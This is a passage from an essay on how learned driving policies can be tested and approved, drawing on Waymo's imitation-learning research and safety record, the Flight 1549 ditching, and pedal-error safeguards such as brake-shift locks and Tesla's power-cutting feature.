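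The regulation's fixed delays are easy to check, while Waymo's model should be closer to how people behave when events unfold at different speeds. Neither requires anyone to know why drivers respond as they do. But both describe how a driver reacts to a conflict and leave out the skilled driver's habit of slowing down early enough to avoid one, so a car that matches either benchmark may still lack this part of the skill.

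### What driverless cars in service show

Waymo researchers have used other training methods alongside imitation. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale reported that simply imitating human drivers was inadequate, even with 30 million examples. They added artificial disturbances to the demonstrations and penalized events such as collisions, and the improved model drove a real car. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of city driving with reinforcement learning. This reduced failures in the hardest test scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone.

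These papers are evidence that demonstrations help but need supplementing. They don't establish how much of the driving in Waymo's current cars comes from demonstrations, practice in simulation or rules that engineers wrote.

The cars' safety record is good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The article also reports that California barred the cars from freeways on November 11, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but continued to run its cars on city streets. The company says nobody was hurt in the incidents.

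These results don't establish that imitation produced the first or that its limits caused the second. A Waymo car has sensors facing in every direction and never drives drunk or tired, which would prevent many crashes however the company had trained it. The freeway incidents could have come from too few closures in the demonstrations, a failure to recognise the barriers, an outdated map or a badly written rule. To isolate the effect of imitation, Waymo would have to run otherwise identical cars, trained without demonstrations, on the same roads.

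The injury figures also can't settle how the cars handle the rarest emergencies. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of average human driving would produce only about three deaths.

### Assurance when nobody can state the rule

Most of the evidence for approving a learned policy has to come from what the machine does, because a regulator can't approve the policy by reading its rules. A written reason from the model doesn't solve this, since it may have had no effect on the path the machine took.

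Flight 1549 shows the risk of not testing the behaviour itself. Regulators had certified the A320 for ditching on the assumption that its pilots would touch down gently enough to leave the fuselage mostly intact. They had checked that the aircraft's systems worked as the procedure required, but the NTSB found that no one had tested whether pilots could fly the procedure without engines. It called for such a demonstration in future. A driverless car likewise needs a test of whether it can handle an emergency from beginning to end. Waymo does this by comparing its car with an imaginary driver in staged conflicts, and it can make the test stricter by shortening that driver's response time.

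The tests also have to include the right emergencies. Rare ones take a long time to turn up in ordinary driving. Staging them is quicker, but someone has to think of them first. US Airways trained its pilots for the failure of both engines, but the exercise began at 25,000 feet and at least one engine always restarted. The crew of Flight 1549 had far less time, because they lost both engines below 3,000 feet, and neither engine recovered.

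An operator can keep a machine out of conditions where it has had little testing. Waymo, for example, kept its cars on city streets while it investigated their behaviour at freeway closures. The operator doesn't need to explain the fault to do this, but it does need to know the conditions in which the fault occurs. Keeping the cars off freeways would not solve the problem if they also misread closures on city streets.

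Independent safeguards can work without a diagnosis of that kind. In the late 1980s, carmakers began fitting a lock that keeps the gear lever in park until the driver presses the brake. Schmidt and Young credit it with reducing sudden accelerations at start-up by about 60%. Drivers did not have to understand or admit their mistake. However, the lock has no effect once the car is in gear, which is when most of the pedal errors in the police reports happened.

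Tesla's software is meant to counter some of these later errors by cutting power when the sensors suggest that the driver has hit the wrong pedal. NHTSA found that this feature had activated in only about 13% of the sudden acceleration crashes with log data. Its designers had assumed that the car would be moving straight towards an obstacle, but in most of the crashes the driver was turning sharply.

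Safeguards can also interfere with each other. The A320's stall protection let the captain pull the stick fully back without losing control, but it also limited how far he could raise the nose to soften the landing. Alarms about the ground, which he could already see, probably blocked the warning about a speed problem he had not noticed.
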